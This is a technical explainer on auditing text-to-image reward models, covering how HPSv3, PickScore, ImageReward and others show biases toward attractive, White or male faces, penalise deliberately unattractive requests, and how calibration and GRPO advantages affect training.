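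The agreement is weaker than it looks. Under GRPO, ImageReward and HPS ended only 0.08 points apart, and on T2I-CompBench, the benchmark that supplied the training prompts, GRPO put the three rewards in the opposite order. A best-of-n result therefore applies to the prompts and measure used to obtain it. It can also miss a serious failure. Su's reward without shared-image pairs was only marginally worse than the full version in best-of-n selection, but it lowered GenEval accuracy in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection chooses among images the base model already produces, so a short training run is needed to test the reward on the new kinds of images that appear during training.

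### A short test protocol

1. Define the intended property in one sentence. Generate about ten images per prompt with the base model, using the kinds of prompts planned for training.
2. Have at least three people judge each image for that property, and measure how often each person agrees with the rest. This shows how much room a better reward would have.
3. Compute the reward's within-prompt accuracy on these images, with a confidence interval that resamples whole prompts. Use more than 30 prompts: with that number, the interval for QwenVQAScore ran from 0.685 to 0.823. Report results with ties counted as errors and with ties left out.
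4. Score the same pairs with an aesthetic predictor that ignores the prompt. A reward meant to measure faithfulness should beat it clearly.
5. Run a shared-image test with one detail changed in the prompt, and report position, counting and attributes separately. Compare the reward with its own untrained base model.
6. Run a test on pairs of images from one generator that differ only in the intended property. If a judge sees both images together, use both orders.
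7. Apply best-of-n selection at several values of n, up to about 50, and measure the chosen images with something other than the reward.
8. Train for about 50 iterations and measure the intended property independently at several checkpoints. Reject the reward if the property declines while the reward rises.

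## Where reward models fail: rater bias, unusual requests and new generators

Average accuracy can hide a group of prompts on which the reward is usually wrong. Suppose 95% of test pairs come from ordinary prompts, where a reward ranks 70% correctly, and 5% come from prompts for grainy or gloomy pictures, where it ranks 30% correctly. Overall accuracy is 68%, close to the figure for ordinary prompts alone. A developer has to measure accuracy separately for each group of prompts to map the reward's domain of validity.

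Reward models fail on particular groups for two main reasons. Sometimes the raters' choices didn't reflect the property they were meant to measure. The reward model then learns the raters' bias, and a test set from the same raters cannot expose it. In other cases, the prompts or images are unlike the training data, so the reward model extrapolates from pairs in which other things mattered. Collecting ratings for the missing kinds of prompts or images can fix this second problem, but collecting more ratings from biased raters only makes the model fit their bias more closely.

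Fresh judgements can help tell these causes apart. A developer can ask people the general question the original raters answered, then a narrow question about the intended property. If the reward agrees with the general answers but not the narrow ones, the problem is in the original ratings. If it agrees with neither, the training data probably lacked such cases.

### Attractive faces

People who compare two portraits for image quality are partly judging how attractive the faces are. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) measured this with 47 participants in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. They believed all the faces were generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the images by fidelity and quality, others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, they rated each face's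 attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The main analysis compares only the two photographs in each set, because neither has generation faults. Participants tended to rank the photograph with the more attractive face higher, whether they were judging fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetics (p = 0.0006). Asking about fidelity rather than aesthetics reduced the bias (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive.

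This kind of bias could distort leaderboards such as Arena, which turn votes into Elo ratings. A lead of d points means an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 contests between less attractive real photographs, with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and more attractive generated faces, with an average of 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, an expected win rate of 67%. When the real faces were more attractive, by 63.5 to 53.7, they led by only 12 points, though the attractiveness gap was also much smaller. The researchers chose the pairs to bring out the effect, and a real leaderboard mixes faces with many other subjects. The simulation therefore shows that the distortion is possible, but not how large it is on any existing leaderboard.

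To test whether reward models had learned the same bias, Mannering and colleagues used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time in 100 face photographs. Forty attributes and four edit strengths gave 16,000 images. Each reward model scored them with the prompt "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly the scores rose or fell with edit strength. MPS is another preference reward model.

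| Reward | Correlation with "attractive" | Rank among 40 attributes | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1st | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1st | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1st | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1st | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4th | narrow eyes −0.39, necklace −0.34 |
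| LAION aesthetic predictor | – | below 5th | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
| CLIP | – | below 5th | heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

PickScore and HPSv2.1 probably learned their preference for attractive faces from the human choices they were trained on, because CLIP, the model both started from, shows no comparable preference. ImageReward's lower correlation with attractiveness fits that explanation, since its instructions to annotators put the least weight on personal taste. When a detailed caption for each image replaced the generic prompt, ImageReward's correlation disappeared and those of the other preference rewards generally shrank.

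An edit that makes a face more attractive may also change the image in other ways, so it helps to test reward models on unedited photographs too. HPSv3 is suited to this test because its training data included real photographs. On two collections of unedited photographs with human attractiveness labels, its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness. That accounts for only about 12% of the variation in scores, but in the collection that labels 40 attributes, attractiveness predicted the score better than any other attribute.

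The bias carries over into generated images. Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, and a small face generator with PickScore, by backpropagating through the reward. As training went on in both runs, a separate classifier rated the faces as more attractive, and the faces became younger and more often female.

They then tried the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" with ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the starting noise ε to raise the reward. Each step is

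ε ← ε + η·∇[λ·r(image made from ε, prompt) + K(ε)]

where η is the step size, λ sets the weight of the reward and K keeps the noise close to what the generator expects. After 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward, the average predicted attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces had risen from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348 while the images stopped showing what the prompt asked for, which is reward exploitation.

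The strength of the bias depends on the generator as well as the reward. The correlation between HPSv3 scores and predicted attractiveness was 0.35 for portraits from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.09 for those from a version of FLUX.2. Perhaps the newer generator's faces vary less in attractiveness, which would lower the correlation.

Mannering and colleagues also tested a simple correction:

adjusted score = S + β₀·A + β₁

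Here S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness. They fitted the two coefficients on 1,000 images per generator, with a loss that penalises both changes to the score and any remaining statistical dependence on A. For HPSv3 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is subject to errors in the attractiveness classifier, which matched human labels 81% of the time. The correction also has to be switched off when the prompt asks for an attractive face.

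### Race, gender and sexualised images

The race of the people in an image can also shift its score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of matched images that show similar scenes with people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, and kept the same order for unflattering prompts with words such as "dishonest". VQAScore, a yes/no score of the same type as QwenVQAScore, ranked White people highest for flattering prompts and much lower for unflattering ones.

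Gender gaps were largest for prompts that name an occupation, where faces of the gender that holds most of those jobs in US employment statistics tended to score higher. Men's faces still scored higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, but women's faces did not score higher in mostly male jobs. The matched images sometimes differ in details such as earrings or facial hair, so some of each gap may have another cause. The gaps were smaller when images included a uniform or a workplace, which suggests that gender affects the rewards more when an image has few other cues to the occupation.

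These gaps have large effects when an optimiser maximises the reward. Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts that mention neither race nor gender, such as "a photo of a doctor working at the hospital", and searched for starting noise that produced a doctor of a particular race and gender. They then used ReNO to raise the reward. Among people who were not White at the start, a classifier labelled 89.2% as White after optimisation with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who started as White nearly always stayed White. Optimising for ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men.

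PickScore's most serious fault was sexualisation. On prompts for everyday scenes, such as a person holding a phone, optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The optimised images showed more bare skin and sometimes nudity, although no prompt called for it.

The race classifier assigns each image to the group whose average photograph is closest in CLIP's encoding, so a change in lighting or style could account for part of the shift. ReNO also changes only the noise, so it shows which way a reward pushes images but not how far training with a KL penalty would move them. Training can have a similar effect, however. When Mannering and colleagues trained their face generator with PickScore, many faces that were not White became White.

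These biases may come from the network a reward model starts from, as well as from raters. CLIP wasn't trained on preference ratings but generally ranked photographs of Black people last, and reward models that start from CLIP may inherit its associations. Comparing a reward model with its starting network, as in the shared-image test, shows how much preference training added to the bias.

The direction of the drift also varies. Optimising for ImageReward turned women into men in the occupation scenes. But when Mannering and colleagues optimised 300 portraits for HPSv2.1, 61 men became women and only 3 women became men. No standard correction will suit every reward, so developers have to test the exact reward they use on the kinds of prompts they plan to train on.

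### Requests for deliberately unattractive images

Most people who write prompts want good-looking pictures, so the better-looking image is a reasonable choice in most rated pairs. A conventionally pretty image fails when the prompt asks for blur, murk or clashing colours, but a reward model may have been trained on few such cases.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built a test from 300 captions of everyday photographs. For each caption they chose two to four visual dimensions, such as lighting, colour or detail, from VisionReward, a dataset whose raters score each dimension separately. A language model then rewrote the caption to request what the rating guide describes as a bad result on those dimensions. Ten generators then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption.

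A reward model passes if, given the rewritten prompt, it scores the more faithful image higher. Guo and colleagues used a large vision-language model to label which image was more faithful, and its labels agreed closely with human ratings (weighted kappa 0.80). They excluded pairs labeled as ties.

| Scorer | Trained on preferences | Accuracy (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5 | 0.888 |
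| CLIP | No | 91.3 | 0.810 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1 | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2 | 0.709 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1 | 0.385 |

HPSv3 scored the less faithful image higher in 62% of the pairs. In one pair, the prompt specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality look. HPSv3 gave the image that matched the prompt a score of 0.17 and the conventional image a score of 11.56.

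The other four preference rewards started from CLIP or BLIP and did worse than those networks, which already had the necessary skill. HPSv3 started from a different network, which Guo and colleagues did not test, so its result is harder to attribute to preference training.

The failure on unattractive images comes partly from a gap in the data, but the raters' instructions probably also contributed by skewing the ratings. Ma and colleagues told the HPSv3 raters to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, and warned them against considering only the match between text and image. According to Abdel Magid and colleagues, the HPSv2 annotators had to prioritize image quality over the match with the prompt. A reward model trained on such choices may score a pretty but unfaithful image above a faithful but less attractive one, as the raters would have.

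### Negative emotions

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated images of happy people and edited them to show anger, fear or sadness, aiming to change only the facial expression. They then gave each scorer a prompt describing the negative emotion and checked whether the edited image scored higher than the original.

| Scorer (accuracy, %) | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96 | 79 | 95 |
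| HPSv2 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| ImageReward | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv3 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher than the angry one 81% of the time. The conference poster *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026) includes one face that HPSv3 scored 14.6 when happy, 12.8 when sad, 11.4 when angry and 10.6 when afraid.

Generators trained with such rewards have a similar weakness. DanceFlux is FLUX.1 dev trained further with a GRPO method on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. Guo and colleagues prompted both generators with 30 neutral scenes with an emotion filled in, cropped the faces and used BLIP to score how well each showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored lower than FLUX.1 dev on anger (0.27 versus 0.51), fear (0.33 versus 0.50) and sadness (0.36 versus 0.48), but higher on happiness (0.61 versus 0.50).

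DanceFlux also often failed to follow the rewritten captions. In about 64% of cases, its image from the rewritten caption matched that caption no better than its image from the original caption did. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore had a milder effect. Its images shifted less towards the requested look, but the number that shifted in the right direction did not fall significantly.

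### Real photographs and paintings

The images in these tests came from generators, so the low scores might have reflected generation faults. Guo and colleagues therefore selected 2,928 photographs from AVA, a dataset drawn from photography websites. Each photograph had deliberate blur, grain, extreme exposure or a similar effect. A language model described each one twice, once including its style and once covering only its content. A generator then made a clean image from the content-only description.

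Even with the full description, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15. A faithful reward should score the photograph higher. The gap was 13.2 points for photographs that imitate damaged or ageing film and about 8 for intentional blur. AVA dates from 2012, so the photographs' low resolution may account for some of the difference.

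HPSv3 was trained on photographs, but mainly on conventionally beautiful ones. Ma and colleagues collected about 5 million high-quality images from the internet, scored them with an aesthetic model, discarded those below a threshold and kept the highest-scoring images in each category, about 58,000 in all. Few deliberately blurred or grainy photographs are likely to have survived. A list of data sources would not show this bias in the selection.

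About 10,000 paintings also scored low, averaging 5.86 on HPSv3. That would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's own leaderboard in August 2025, below most modern generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while conventionally attractive generated images often score between 10 and 15. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their content was recognisable.

This is weaker evidence than the photograph test, because the paintings and the leaderboard images have different prompts, and GRPO compares only outputs for the same prompt.

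### How filtering removes unusual tastes

Developers often discard pairs on which raters disagree, because disagreement can mean that a rater was careless or the question was unclear. Ma and colleagues kept a pair from their own annotation only if its confidence score was at least 0.95. By their account, this rule applied to 652,000 of the about 1.52 million pairs in HPSv3's training data, though Guo and colleagues describe it as if it covered all of them. A filtering model selected another 250,000 pairs from HPDv2, the older HPSv2 dataset. The rest came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney.

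Such a filter can exaggerate the majority's preference. Suppose 20% of people prefer grainy photographs to clean ones, nine raters judge each pair, and the filter requires 95% agreement. A pair then survives only if all nine raters choose the same image. They all choose the clean photograph with probability 0.8⁹, about 13%, and the grainy one with probability 0.2⁹, about one in two million. The split of 80 to 20 becomes almost 100 to 0 in the surviving pairs, so the reward model learns a much stronger preference than people have. HPSv3's confidence score is not a simple vote share, so its exact figures would differ.

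The choice of raters can narrow the data before any filtering. About 89% of the HPSv3 raters were between 18 and 40. Guo and colleagues add that to take part, raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, which would exclude some people with unusual taste as well as careless raters.

Filtering makes sense for questions with a correct answer, such as whether a hand has a sixth finger, because most disagreement about them is error. Disagreement about taste is information that a developer can keep by training on the vote shares, so that a pair with an 80 to 20 split has a target probability of 0.8.

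### When a general taste should give way

A generator needs a default look, because most prompts leave lighting, colour and finish unspecified. A default that matches majority taste will disappoint the fewest people. General preference scores help with ordinary requests, as best-of-n selection with PickScore showed. A developer might also argue that blur and noise are technical flaws, so a reward should penalise them.

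Guo and colleagues accept that a general preference can be a reasonable default, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. Of the dimensions they tested, they think only poor clarity could count as a technical flaw, and even blur can convey motion or mood. They also worry that users who always receive polished images will come to accept them as correct, and that these users' later ratings will train the next reward model.

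The disagreement is about whether a generator that can produce unattractive images on request must get worse at attractive ones, and the evidence suggests it need not. With ordinary captions, Google's Nano Banana averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3, nearly the same as FLUX.1 dev at 12.2. When the images were generated from the rewritten captions but scored against the original ones, Nano Banana fell to 2.7 and FLUX.1 dev only to 9.1. The larger fall means that Nano Banana departed further from a conventional look when the prompt asked it to.

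A sensible rule is to let general taste decide only what the prompt leaves open. Mannering and colleagues' correction has a similar aim. It is meant to make a score depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. Some prompts are hard to classify. For example, "a tired nurse after a night shift" implies an unglamorous picture without requesting one. For these prompts, a developer can ask people which image fits the prompt better.

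### The case for a narrower taste

The developers of FLUX.1 Krea, an open text-to-image generator released on July 31 (Krea, 2025), rejected the idea of a general taste. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes the team's argument that large and varied data help with anatomy, rendered text and faithfulness to the prompt because these have right answers, but that mixing different people's aesthetic tastes produces an average that satisfies nobody. For example, if one user loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a reward trained on both users' preferences will serve neither well.

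A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose half the raters favour image F, a fashion photograph, and half favour M, a minimalist drawing, while C is a compromise. Each group prefers its favourite to C 60% of the time, and prefers C to the other group's favourite 90% of the time. Against F, the compromise then wins

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

of votes, and the same against M. If F and M split the votes evenly, a Bradley-Terry reward gives both the same score and gives C a score about 0.62 higher, because log(0.65 / 0.35) ≈ 0.62. Training on this reward moves the generator towards an image that is neither group's favourite.

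The Krea team also found that the LAION aesthetic predictor favours women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images, which are typical of the "AI look". They instead started from a generator supplied by Black Forest Labs (BFL) and aligned FLUX.1 Krea to their own taste. According to BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement, the model beat earlier open generators in human preference tests and matched BFL's closed FLUX1.1 pro. Guo and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Krea followed their rewritten captions best among the FLUX generators they tested.

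These results don't isolate the effect of a narrower taste. FLUX.1 Krea started from an earlier, less processed version of the generator than its rivals, and Guo and colleagues suggest this may account for its flexibility. A reward trained on a narrow taste is also valid for fewer kinds of image. One trained on fashion photographs could score minimalist drawings badly, although the developer at least knows what it rewards.

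*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Krea trained its next generator towards a chosen taste. All the human preference labels came from people in the company who knew the model's weaknesses. The final reinforcement learning stage used separate rewards for aesthetics, prompt faithfulness, rendered text and structural faults. For most of the training data, Krea used quality filters only to discard extremely poor images, because such filters can mistake deliberate motion blur for a defect.

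### Richly detailed images

HPSv3 gives polished images too much credit, but some older rewards may give detailed images too little. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, traced the problem to CLIP and BLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They approximate CLIP's score as

score ≈ I(v; t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) is the information in the image, and I(v; t) is the information they share. Suppose the text contains 4 units, all of which appear in the image. If the image contains nothing else, the score is 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. A detailed background that adds 5 units lowers the score to 4 / √(4 × 9) ≈ 0.67, even though the image still shows everything in the prompt. CLIP doesn't literally compute these quantities, so the formula is an analogy and not a proof.

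To test the idea, Ba and colleagues had a language model expand short prompts, then compared the images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo made from the short and expanded prompts. With the expanded prompts, the average CLIP score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and the average ImageReward score from 0.955 to 0.914. PickScore and HPSv2 barely changed, while the aesthetic predictor's average score rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

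Ba and colleagues made 360,000 images from expanded prompts and assumed that each was better than the Pick-a-Pic user's preferred image for the same request. PickScore agreed with this ordering 75.4% of the time, HPSv2 71.6% and ImageReward 58.0%. ImageReward therefore clearly scored the detailed images too low, but PickScore and HPSv2 usually scored them above the preferred images.

The assumed ordering is uncertain because Ba and colleagues report no human vote confirming it. Their own reward models reached 100% accuracy on these pairs but only about 65% on pairs judged by people, where PickScore reached 74.8%. The perfect score suggests that the new models learned to recognise images made from expanded prompts, which is easier than judging quality.

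Their training experiment provides better evidence. Ten people compared the generators on 300 prompts. They preferred the one trained with the new image-only reward to the original 70.9% of the time, and to the one trained with PickScore 61.7% of the time. Training with PickScore also lowered the generator's GenEval score for colours from 0.80 to 0.74. A reward can therefore harm a strong generator even if it ranks most detailed images correctly.

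### Images from newer generators

Reward models become less reliable as generators improve, because the images they rank look less like their training data. Ma and colleagues trained the HPSv3 network on several datasets and tested each version on HPDv2 and on HPDv3, a newer set that adds real photographs and images from generators such as FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3.

| Training data (accuracy, %) | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
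|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 only | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| ImageReward only | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Pick-a-Pic only | 80.2 | 64.9 |
| Full HPSv3 mix | 85.4 | 76.9 |

The version trained on HPDv2 alone scores nearly 16 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPDv2. Much of that drop reflects harder pairs, since even the version trained on the full mix does worse on HPDv3. But training on the full mix instead of HPDv2 alone adds 10.3 points on HPDv3 and only 3.1 on HPDv2. The difference of about 7 points is a rough estimate of how much the model loses by training without the newer images. Developers should repeat this kind of comparison whenever the base model changes.

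### Prompt groups for an audit

The groups below suit a general preference reward for a text-to-image generator. Each group should have about 100 pairs from different prompts, with at least three people judging each pair on the narrow property being tested. With 100 pairs, a measured accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±10 points, which is precise enough to detect failures as large as HPSv3's on anger, but not small ones.

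It also helps to record the average score gap within each pair and divide it, as GRPO does, by the typical standard deviation of scores among images made from one prompt. The ratio indicates how strongly a bias will influence training. If a group fails, the developer can correct the score, collect ratings for that group or switch the reward off for those prompts. Counting and spatial prompts, where many rewards are weak, need their own groups.

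| Prompt group | Example prompt | Images to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | "a lighthouse at dusk" | Two images from the base model | Low accuracy here makes the other results hard to interpret |
| Portraits with looks unspecified | "a photo of a bus driver" | Equal image quality, one face more attractive | The attractive face usually scores higher |
| Unflattering details | "a man with acne scars and crooked teeth" | One faithful image, one flattering image | The flattering image scores higher |
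| Occupations | "a photo of a judge" | Matched images that differ in race, gender or age | One group consistently scores higher |
| Everyday scenes with people | "a woman reading on a train" | Best-of-50 selections and random images | The selections show more bare skin or fewer kinds of people |
| Negative emotions | "an angry child at a kitchen table" | The same face, angry and happy | The happy face scores higher |
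| Deliberate technical effects | "a blurred, grainy night photo of a dog" | One image with the effect, one without | The clean image scores higher |
| Unconventional art | "a rough charcoal sketch of a crowd" | The requested style and a polished version | The polished version scores higher |
| Requests for simplicity | "a plain red circle on a white background" | One plain image, one ornate image | The ornate image scores higher |
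| Short prompts with detailed results | "a castle" | Two faithful images, of which people prefer the more detailed | The sparse image scores higher |
| A new base model | The ordinary requests again | Pairs from the old generator and pairs from the new one | Accuracy drops on the new generator's images |

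## What a difference in score means: calibration and uncertainty

Preference accuracy depends only on which image in a pair scores higher, not on the size of the gap. A reward model has good *calibration* if the size of the gap matches how strongly people prefer one image to the other. A reward model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. If a developer multiplies all of its scores by 10, every pair keeps its ranking, but a gap of 0.5 becomes 5, and the preference implied by the Bradley-Terry formula rises from 62% to more than 99%.

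The size of a score difference matters when a developer combines several rewards, decides which comparisons to trust, or judges whether a small increase is worthwhile.

### Measuring calibration error

The check needs pairs that people have judged and that played no part in training the reward model. The developer converts each score gap to a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, groups pairs with similar probabilities, and compares the average prediction in each group with the share of people who chose the higher-scoring image. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by group size:

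ECE = sum over groups of (pairs in group / all pairs) × |predicted share − observed share|

In this made-up example, 1,000 pairs have only four sizes of gap. The last column belongs to the correction described below.

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted share | Observed share | Difference (points) | Predicted share with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 400 | 56% | 53% | 3 | 53% |
| 1.0 | 300 | 73% | 62% | 11 | 62% |
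| 2.0 | 200 | 88% | 72% | 16 | 73% |
| 3.2 | 100 | 96% | 84% | 12 | 83% |

The ECE is 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 11 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 12 = 8.9 percentage points. Larger gaps go with stronger preferences, so the ranking is informative, but the reward is overconfident at every gap size.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), which concerns language reward models, describes a mistake that is easy to make in this calculation. If the developer always lists the image that people chose first, the first image wins every time, and only a reward that gives it a 100% chance of winning in every pair can have zero error. The table avoids this by ordering each pair by score. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating uncertainty in language reward models, avoids it by counting each pair twice, once in each order.

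ECE is also a rough measure. With 100 pairs, an observed share of 84% has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfectly calibrated reward would show some error. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out within a group. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between predictions and people's answers, which doesn't require grouping.

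### Temperature scaling

The standard correction divides every gap by one positive number, the temperature T:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid((r(A) − r(B)) / T)

A temperature T above 1 moves predictions towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away from it. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest average −log P(chosen image preferred) on a set of calibration pairs. In the example, the best value is about 2, which cuts the ECE from 8.9 points to 0.3. The rankings don't change, so preference accuracy stays the same.

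The test pairs should come from different prompts than the calibration pairs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted one temperature per scorer on 11,026 pairs and tested on 11,535 pairs that shared no prompts with the first set.

The calibration pairs should also preserve disagreement among raters. If 70% of people prefer image A, a majority vote records only that A won, and a temperature fitted to such votes will be too low. Dogah measured this effect in image and language classifiers, using datasets with about 50 to 100 human answers per item. In all nine comparisons, the temperature fitted to the full spread of answers was 1.26 to 3.48 times the one fitted to single labels. These were small classifiers, not reward models, but the same reasoning applies. Calibration can use one vote per pair from a randomly chosen person, because 70% of such votes will go to A, but it should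 not use pairs that have passed an agreement filter like HPSv3's.

*Isotonic regression* is a more flexible correction. As *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains, it fits a step function that never decreases, with no other assumption about its shape. It can therefore correct a reward that is overconfident only for large score gaps, but fitting it takes more pairs than fitting a single temperature.

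Some reward scores need a scale factor before their differences can be converted into preference probabilities. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows two images of an apple and a deer with PickScores of 0.227 and 0.208, whereas other papers report PickScores of around 22, a scale about 100 times larger. The gap of 0.019 implies a 50.5% preference on the smaller scale and 87% on the larger one. A developer who takes scores from one implementation and a temperature from another will get meaningless probabilities.

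Scores that are probabilities need a different conversion. VQAScore lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between two scores can't imply a preference above 73%, the same limit as in Su and colleagues' yes/no training. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) instead estimates the preference for an output with score s over one with score s′ as s / (s + s′). Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 then imply a 67% preference.

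### How well calibrated are actual rewards?

Published calibration errors for image and video preference rewards are hard to find. The closest measurement is in *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which predicts rewards for control tasks from camera images. Its expected calibration error was 4.3 points with temperature scaling and 0.1 with isotonic regression. However, the true reward in those tasks is known exactly, so the model did not have to predict disagreement among people.

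Most of the remaining evidence comes from language reward models. *RewardUQ* reports errors below 10 points for models trained on one preference dataset and tested on another. Smaller models made more predictions near 50% and were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear preference. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the score gaps on half of a test set and measured an error of 2.76 points on the other half.

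*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model's error was 10.6 points, compared with 26.7 for the baseline language model, and fell to 5.2 when training also used labels of good, normal or bad. These figures measure error in predicting those quality levels, so they can't be compared with errors measured on pairs.

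Papers on image and video rewards often use "calibrated" to mean something other than having accurate probabilities. *Aligning Human Sense* (Zhai, Cheng et al., 2026) trained a scorer on videos whose four annotators nearly agreed, then used it to replace the ratings of the other videos. The paper calls the result calibrated preference data, but evaluates its reward model by pairwise accuracy, which does not measure whether probabilities are calibrated. Replacing disputed ratings with a model's estimates also removes the disagreement that a calibrated probability should reflect.

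### Scores for different prompts

Training on ordinary preference pairs determines score gaps within a prompt but leaves the level for each prompt open. Let b(c) be any number that depends only on the prompt c, and add it to every score for that prompt. For two images x₁ and x₂,

[r(x₁, c) + b(c)] − [r(x₂, c) + b(c)] = r(x₁, c) − r(x₂, c)

Adding an offset b(c) to every score for prompt c does not change the predictions or the loss, so people's choices provide no evidence about b(c). If an image of a cat scores 2.1 and an image of seven forks scores 0.4, it does not follow that the cat image is better or more faithful to its prompt. Similar prompts probably have similar offsets, because the same network scores them all, but the loss does not guarantee this.

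Fixing the offset does not solve the problem. *RewardUQ* describes a penalty for training ensembles that keeps the two scores in each pair centred on zero. With such a penalty, a prompt whose images all fail tends to have the same average score as one whose images all succeed.

A developer should therefore check a cut-off before using it for all prompts, and should not compare average scores from different sets of prompts. Comparing two generators on the same prompts is safe, because each prompt's offset appears in both averages and cancels.

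The offset b(c) could also make a reward fail the shared-image test even if it ranked images correctly within each prompt. This may have lowered the older reward models' results, but it cannot fully explain them, because such models were also close to chance in Tang and colleagues' spatial test, which scores both images against one prompt. Training on shared-image pairs also provides some evidence about the offsets.

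Labels on a fixed scale provide much more information. Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort users' reactions to chatbot answers into four levels, from rejection to satisfaction, and trained a reward model to predict the level. Its scores separated well-received from badly received answers across different conversations better than the scores of conventional reward models did. An image developer could collect ratings of single images in the same way.

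The best temperature can differ between prompts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that one correction fitted to all prompts cannot capture these differences. A developer can check for them by computing the calibration error separately for each prompt group in the audit.

### Equal advantages from unequal gaps

These offsets do not affect GRPO, but its advantages also do not reflect the overall size of the score gaps within a group. Converting scores to preferences shows how different two groups with the same advantages can be.

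| Scores of four images | Advantages | Implied share preferring the best to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00, 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 51% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 95% |

In the first group, the reward model predicts that people would be almost evenly split between the best and worst images. Temperature scaling does not change the advantages, because dividing every score by T also divides the standard deviation by T.

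The harm this does depends on what causes the small gaps. Random errors favour different features in different groups, so they mostly cancel out and only slow training down, but a consistent bias accumulates. If a reward gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.01, training pushes towards saturation in every group of otherwise equal images, as strongly as it would if the gap were large.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reward exploitation in GRPO to this effect, which they call "illusory advantage". They trained FLUX.1-dev with several rewards that score one image at a time. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within a group, and it failed sooner, as the explanation predicts. But the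 two rewards differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Their mathematical argument also overstates the effect. They write the update as 1/σ times a term containing each image's deviation from the group's average score, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and conclude that a small σ makes the update large. But if all the gaps between scores shrink by a factor of 100, the deviations and σ both shrink by that factor, so the update stays the same size. Near-ties therefore receive the same weight as clear differences, which is still far too much.

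### Replacing scores with win rates

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, uses a vision-language model that looks at two images together and picks the better one. The reward for image i is its win rate against the other G − 1 images in its group:

wᵢ = number of comparisons that image i wins / (G − 1)

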